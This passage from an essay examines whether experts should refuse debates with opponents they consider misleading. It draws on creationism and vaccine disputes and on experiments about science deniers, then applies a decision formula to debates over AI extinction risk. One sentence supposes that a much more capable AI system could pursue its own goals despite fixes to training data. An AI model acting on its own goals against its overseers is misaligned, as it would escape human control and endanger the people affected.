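Counting laws also treats a weak law as equal to a strong one. Kayser-Bril complained that politicians in the European Union who repeated the extinction warning went on to weaken existing rules, and a rising number of laws would not show that.

### If the danger is real

Häggström argues that the more important issue is whether AI really could destroy humanity. If the danger is a "ghost story", as Whittaker calls it, he accepts that the case for moving resources elsewhere is strong. If it is real, work on it is essential and attempts to silence it are misguided. Calling this work a "distraction" assumes that the danger isn't real, since nobody would complain that a fire alarm was distracting people from their work if the building were on fire.

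He thinks the danger is real, for much the same reasons as other risk proponents, and complains that ethics critics rarely explain what is wrong with those reasons, and that their explanations are weak when they do. This complaint is unfair to Richards and colleagues, whose argument about checkpoints is at least a serious attempt, but it describes many of the short dismissals that critics give to journalists. He then speculates about the critics' psychology, suggesting for instance that people who see the world as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to take in a threat that would kill everyone. This speculation is the weakest part of his essay, as he more or less admits, and it does not show that the critics are wrong.

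Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends only partly on whether the risk is real. Discussing an imaginary risk might take no attention from other problems, and a real risk can still get too much attention, just as a hospital can overspend on one real disease.

Häggström expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but reports that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. One exception, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, rejects the distraction claim but then makes a similar one in reverse, that the politics of AI ethics has turned "safety" into a toxic word in Washington and made officials less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. It offers no more data for this claim than most ethics critics offer for theirs.

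El Louadi offers one reply to the argument that a real danger must come first, warning that people may come to accept present harms in order to avert an apocalypse. This would be a loss even if they remained fully aware of those harms. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't rule this out, since a person can consider job losses serious and still think them worth bearing.

The ethics critics give their best answer when they accept, for the sake of argument, that humanity could be destroyed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens no longer believe official information, for example, would cope badly with an engineered pandemic. On this view, reducing present harms also helps protect humanity's future, so somebody who fears extinction should want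 disinformation to get more attention.

This is a good reason to work on present harms, but the paper is, by its own description, a first step, and it does not estimate how much such damage adds to the risk. The answer also works better for some harms than others. Making developers test their systems and report failures could help against both discrimination and loss of control. Removing bias from training data would make a hiring program fairer, but it would probably do little to stop a much more capable system from pursuing its own goals.

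## Whether refusing to appear or changing the format works better

A speaker who thinks a debate will do more harm than good can turn down the invitation or ask the organiser to change the format. Biologists and vaccine researchers have faced this choice for decades, because creationists and opponents of vaccination keep challenging them to debates.

### Biologists and creationists

Stephen Jay Gould, the American palaeontologist, thought debates rewarded the wrong skill. *Then A Miracle Occurs* (2004), an essay by Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society for the National Center for Science Education, quotes remarks Gould made after an Arkansas trial over creationism. A good debater, Gould said, never defends a position of his own and only chips away at his opponent's. He thought he could tie with creationists in a debate but not beat them. They did badly in court, where they had to answer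 direct questions about the evidence for their own beliefs.

Richard Dawkins, the British evolutionary biologist, worried more about giving creationists legitimacy. In 2009 the president of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, asked him why he wouldn't debate Stephen Meyer, one of its leading writers. According to *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won’t Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009), on Meyer's website, Dawkins replied that such debates give creationists "a kind of respectability". *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists*, in The Christian Post, reports an interview four years later in which he credited Gould with the point that creationists have won as soon as a scientist agrees to appear.

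At least one opponent more or less confirmed this. Phillip Johnson, the law professor who founded the intelligent design movement, wrote in 2001 that he would debate only if the other side put "a significant figure at risk", and he named Dawkins and Gould. *Kim Sterelny's Dawkins vs. Gould* (Finkelman, 2008) describes their response, a draft letter in which Dawkins wrote that he and Gould would rather debate each other.

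Other scientists thought refusal was a mistake. Edwords (1982), in *Creation-Evolution Debates*, set out the arguments on both sides and favoured debating. He argued that if no scientist turns up, the creationist speaks unopposed and emphasises the refusal. He also thought so many debates had already taken place that stopping would suggest the creationists had the better case. Edwords was not neutral, since he debated creationists himself and believed scientists had begun to win.

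Edwords gives the example of the biologist Ken Miller, who debated the creationist Henry Morris in Tampa in September 1981. Before accepting, Miller asked a local scientist whether a debate might make things worse in the public schools. The schools had already decided to teach creationism, so he judged that it couldn't. By the time he returned in March 1982, the school board had put the plan on hold. Edwords thinks a court decision in Arkansas was probably the main reason, though teachers told Miller that his debate had helped.

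Russell Doolittle, a protein chemist, fared worse that autumn in a debate with the creationist Duane Gish. Christianity Today's *How am I going to face my wife?* (1981) reports that by all accounts Gish won easily, and that Doolittle called himself "devastated". The preacher Jerry Falwell, who had arranged the debate, planned to spend up to half a million dollars broadcasting it.

Shermer agreed to debate the creationist Kent Hovind in 2004 after another speaker dropped out, because he thought such events would happen anyway and he might reach undecided people. When he asked who believed in God, about 95% of the audience raised their hands. He decided afterwards that he had been wrong to accept and would not do it again. But he objected specifically to debating a settled question in front of a partisan crowd, and he made an exception for truly debatable subjects if the format was fair and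 the forum balanced.

### Peter Hotez and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

In June 2023 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a Democratic presidential candidate, went on Joe Rogan's podcast and repeated his claim that routine vaccinations cause autism. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, called this nonsense. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr* reports that Rogan then offered $100,000 for a debate and Elon Musk said Hotez was afraid of one. Other people added money until the offer reached $2 million, according to the American Medical Association's interview *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*.

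Hotez gave the association two reasons for declining. He said scientists usually test claims by submitting papers for review and presenting results to critical colleagues, not by debating. He also knew Kennedy's methods from telephone calls that the National Institutes of Health had asked him to make. Whenever researchers ruled out one supposed cause of autism, Kennedy moved on to another, from the MMR vaccine to thimerosal to the spacing of injections. Hotez expected Kennedy to do the same in public, making a new false claim each time Hotez refuted one.

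He was willing to go back on Rogan's show alone. The Daily Beast's *Here's Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr* argued that he should also have accepted the debate. It quoted the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan, who thought debates between experts and cranks could only "elevate the cranks".

NPR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) attributes the harassment, threats and public confrontations Hotez faced to his refusal. Hotez thought the attacks had started a few days before Rogan's offer, when Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, called him a criminal online. The refusal still gave people a reason to pursue him, and one vaccine sceptic went to his home to ask why he wouldn't debate.

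Hotez's refusal also didn't keep Kennedy off the air. Kennedy's campaign told Fox News that Rogan had already invited him back, and that the show would be "a conversation rather than a debate" because no prominent advocate of the vaccines would face him (*Peter Hotez says he doesn't want to debate vaccines with Robert Kennedy*). Rogan's programme didn't respond when Fox News asked about this.

### What happens when nobody answers

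Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, of the University of Erfurt, tested whether it is better to answer someone like Kennedy or leave him unopposed. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five of the experiments were about vaccination against dysomeria, a disease the researchers had invented, and one was about climate change. Scientific American's *How to Debate a Science Denier* covered the experiments in 2019.

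Participants heard or read a radio discussion with a science denier, the researchers' term for someone who rejects a scientific consensus and accepts only evidence that suits him. In the vaccine experiments he argued, for instance, that nobody should have to take a vaccine that wasn't 100% safe. Schmid and Betsch randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

- nobody answered the denier;
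- an advocate for science answered with facts, such as the vaccine's safety record;
- the advocate exposed the denier's technique, pointing out that no medical product, not even aspirin, can be 100% safe;
- the advocate did both.

Before and after the discussion, participants rated their attitude to the vaccine (or to climate action) and their intention to act. The table shows the combined results in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

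| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion compared with before, all versions together | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Any answer compared with none | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Facts compared with no facts | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Exposing the technique compared with not exposing it | +0.31 | +0.31 |

Schmid and Betsch found that a denier did the most damage when nobody answered him. Responding with facts and exposing his technique each helped, and doing both was not detectably better than doing one. Some scientists avoid debates because they fear that arguing with a denier will strengthen his supporters' beliefs, but the results showed no sign of this. American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines were influenced the most when nobody answered the denier, and an answer helped them the most, although these comparisons were exploratory.

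An advocate's reply usually reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments people were still generally less favourable to the science after the discussion than before it. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend taking part in most cases, though they would prefer a refusal if it gets the event cancelled. They also accept that an advocate may have to stay away if the format isn't serious or her safety is at risk. Hotez could plausibly have given both reasons.

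The advocate in the study had an easier job than a real debater, giving a prepared reply to each of two arguments while the denier didn't answer back. Doolittle would not have had these advantages against Gish. The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the damage or the benefit lasted.

Hotez had told the American channel MSNBC that he wanted to avoid a "Jerry Springer" atmosphere, after the television host whose guests often fought. Hostility by itself may not matter much to an audience. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans on social media arguments about vaccines and genetically modified food, in which hostility had trivial to small effects on how persuasive either side was. A rapid succession of new claims is a better reason to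 decline, though preparation can help. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* (Betsch, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) recommends training health workers to recognise and expose the techniques that vaccine deniers use in public debates.

### More advocates, or a warning

An organiser might try to prevent the damage by changing the panel or preparing the audience. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested both in three laboratory experiments with 887 German students, again using the invented disease.

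The students watched a mock television discussion with six guests. Some saw three advocates and three deniers, and others saw five advocates and one denier. In the first two experiments, at most one guest from each side spoke, and in some versions no advocate spoke. In the third, all the guests could speak, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them so that the larger side didn't make more points.

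Seating five vaccine advocates against one denier did not reliably protect students' opinion of the vaccine. In the first experiment, with 101 students, the extra advocates seemed to help if one of them answered the denier, but the two larger experiments didn't confirm this. Most students in those experiments had noticed the imbalance, since about four in five remembered exactly how many advocates there had been.

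Forewarning the audience about false balance worked better. Before the discussion, half the students in the second and third experiments read a short explanation of false balance, and the rest read about data protection. The warning reduced the damage to students' intention to get vaccinated and to their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments, but it reduced the damage to their general attitude in only one.

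The warning's benefit was modest. In the two experiments where it helped, it accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how far people's answers changed, after allowing for the other factors. An advocate's reply accounted for 6% to 15%. Organisers can use both, since the warning helped whether or not anyone answered the denier, but if they can do only one, finding a competent opponent is the better choice.

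Schmid and colleagues point out that a warning might work less well on people with less education than university students, and that some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The warning explained false balance and said that viewers might encounter it, without saying whether the coming discussion was an example, so a broadcaster could use the same text for many programmes.

### Working out when to refuse

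These results suggest a simple way to think about an invitation. Suppose a scientist expects her opponent to mislead the audience, and define four quantities:

- *Ha* is the harm if the event goes ahead and nobody rebuts him;
- *Hr* is the harm if she attends and rebuts him;
- *L* is the further harm from the standing that her attendance lends him;
- *q* is the chance that her refusal cancels the event.

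If she attends, the total harm is *Hr* + *L*. If she refuses, the event still goes ahead with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *Ha*. Refusing is better when

(1 − *q*) × *Ha* < *Hr* + *L*

which is the same as

*q* > 1 − (*Hr* + *L*)/*Ha*

The table uses invented numbers, with *Ha* fixed at 10, to show how the threshold moves.

| Harm with a rebuttal (*Hr*) | Standing lent (*L*) | Refuse if the chance of cancellation is above |
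|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 2 | refuse in any case |

The bottom row describes someone who expects to debate as badly as Doolittle did. She should decline to appear, even if her opponent will then speak alone, because she would do little to correct him and her reputation would still add to his credibility.

The Erfurt experiments suggest that *Hr* is usually smaller than *Ha* but greater than zero. They don't measure *L*, because no participant saw a famous scientist agree to share a platform. Levy's argument about invitations gives a reason to think *L* exists, but nobody has a figure for it. In the table, the required chance of cancellation is either 50% or 30%, depending on *L*.

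The formula helps explain why sensible people have made opposite choices. Johnson had said he would debate only a figure like Dawkins or Gould, so if both refused, there would be no debate. That put *q* close to 1 and made refusal an easy decision. But Kennedy had already appeared on Rogan's show and could expect to be invited back. With *q* near zero, Hotez was right to refuse only if a debate would have done more harm than Kennedy speaking alone. Hotez believed it would, because he expected Kennedy to make claims faster than he could answer them, but this is a stronger claim than that a debate would do some harm.

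The formula leaves out several things that matter. Refusing can itself do harm if people conclude that scientists are afraid or have something to hide. If that adds 1 to the harm of refusing, the threshold in the third row rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A well-known scientist may also attract a larger audience. If her reply halves the harm to each viewer but her fame doubles the number of viewers, *Hr* is as large as *Ha*, and any chance of cancellation justifies refusing.

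The organiser may also find somebody else, as happened when Shermer stepped in. The scientist then has to compare herself with her likely replacement, and refusing hurts her side more if she debates well.

### Refusal in the AI dispute

In the Erfurt experiments, the researchers decided who was right by inventing a vaccine and telling participants that health authorities recommended it. Nobody can do that for a debate about AI and extinction, where each side can see itself as the advocate for science and its opponents as the deniers. Bengio could enter LeCun's reassurance into the formula as the misinformation, and LeCun could do the same with Bengio's alarm. If they used the same numbers, they would get the same advice, and the experiments can't show which of them was applying it to the wrong person.

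A speaker should therefore allow for the possibility that she is the one who is mistaken. Suppose she is 60% confident in her position, and suppose that if she is wrong, persuading the audience of her opponent's view would do as much good as it would otherwise do harm. The expected harm of letting him speak alone is then

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

instead of 10. The other two figures in the third row of the table shrink by the same proportion, from 5 to 1 and from 2 to 0.4. The threshold stays at 0.3, but there is much less at stake, so the costs of refusing become more important. If her refusal damages public trust by 1 unit whichever side is right, she should refuse only if

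(1 − *q*) × 2 + 1 < 1.4

which requires *q* to be above 0.8. With complete confidence, the same cost gave a threshold of 0.4. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show why a policy that suits a biologist facing a creationist may not suit an AI researcher facing another AI researcher.

Refusing to appear is also unlikely to cancel anything. Extinction warnings reach the public through films, resignations and lectures that have no opposing speaker, and AI companies can reassure people on their own. Organisers can also usually find another speaker. If an ethics critic turned down a debate like the one in Toronto, her seat would probably go to someone who thinks AI is safe and wants to build it faster. A boycott would work only if a great many critics joined it, and even the leading ethics critics don't boycott debates.

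For most invited experts on either side, accepting is the better choice, provided they can debate competently. An expert who objects to the resolution can agree to appear only if it is changed. Organisers want good speakers, so she has more influence before she accepts than she will have on stage.

### What an organiser can change

Narrowing the resolution is the most useful change, because the resolution determines what a balanced panel would look like. "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100" leaves speakers less room to argue past each other than the Toronto wording did, and researchers are fairly evenly divided on that figure. An organiser who wants to include ethics critics could instead propose that governments should put more effort into preventing present harms than into preventing extinction.

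A well-worded resolution doesn't help if the speakers ignore it. Shermer's debate was supposed to be about whether creation or evolution was the better explanation, but Hovind began by saying he had come to win the audience over to Christ. In Tampa, Morris insisted that the age of the earth had nothing to do with the subject. A moderator has to bring speakers back to the resolution, and can make them answer direct questions about their own positions, as in Gould's courtroom.

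According to Edwords, the biologist David Milne put up drawings of a bird's forelimb and a small dinosaur's in Tucson in 1982, with a blank sheet between them, and challenged Gish to draw an intermediate form that he would accept as evidence of evolution. Neither Gish nor his partner, Morris, would draw anything. An AI moderator could similarly ask each speaker to name something that would change their mind if it happened within two years. The audience would learn something from a refusal, and would have a prediction to check later if the speaker answered.

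Adding a third speaker who thinks extinction is the wrong subject would address the ethics critics' complaint that the usual line-up leaves them out, but none of these experiments tested this. In a debate on a yes-or-no resolution, she would have no side to argue for, and she would take a third of the time from a dispute that is already hard to explain in an evening. A third speaker would work better in a discussion of what governments should do about AI, where each speaker could defend a different priority.

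Adding seats to show how experts are divided seems less promising. A ten-seat panel in proportion to survey answers would represent expert opinion more fairly than two against two, but it would leave each speaker very little time, and the German students saw five people oppose one and were no better protected. But their main ratings were of the vaccine, not of how many experts supported it, so a lopsided panel might still correct an audience's idea of expert opinion.

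Telling the audience where experts stand is easier and clearer. Imundo and Rapp found that doing this reduced the weight people gave to climate deniers. The moderator of an AI debate could read out how the researchers in Grace's survey were split, and should add that few of those invited replied and that the answers date from 2023. Both teams could approve the wording beforehand so that neither spends its opening speech disputing it.

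**Forewarning.** The warning that worked in Erfurt would need care in a debate about AI, because Schmid and colleagues showed that it protected people from a speaker who was wrong but didn't test whether it would also make them dismiss a minority speaker who was right. If nobody says which side has less support, listeners may assume the warning refers to the side they already dislike. An organiser can reduce this risk by saying that equal time doesn't mean equal support among experts, and then giving the survey figures. If tickets are numbered, the organiser could give the warning to a random half of the audience and compare the two halves' answers afterwards.

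**Separate appearances.** Some speakers would rather not debate but are happy to face an audience. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne writes in *The 10 atheists “most wanted to debate” list, and the defeasibility test* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) that he prefers print, or public lectures where he takes questions, because readers and listeners can then consider the evidence at leisure. An organiser could book a risk proponent one week and a sceptic the next, with a well-prepared interviewer for each. The two would not have to answer each other, which is a real loss, but a speaker who isn't trying to win may admit more, as LeCun did about his untested design when Griffiths interviewed him.
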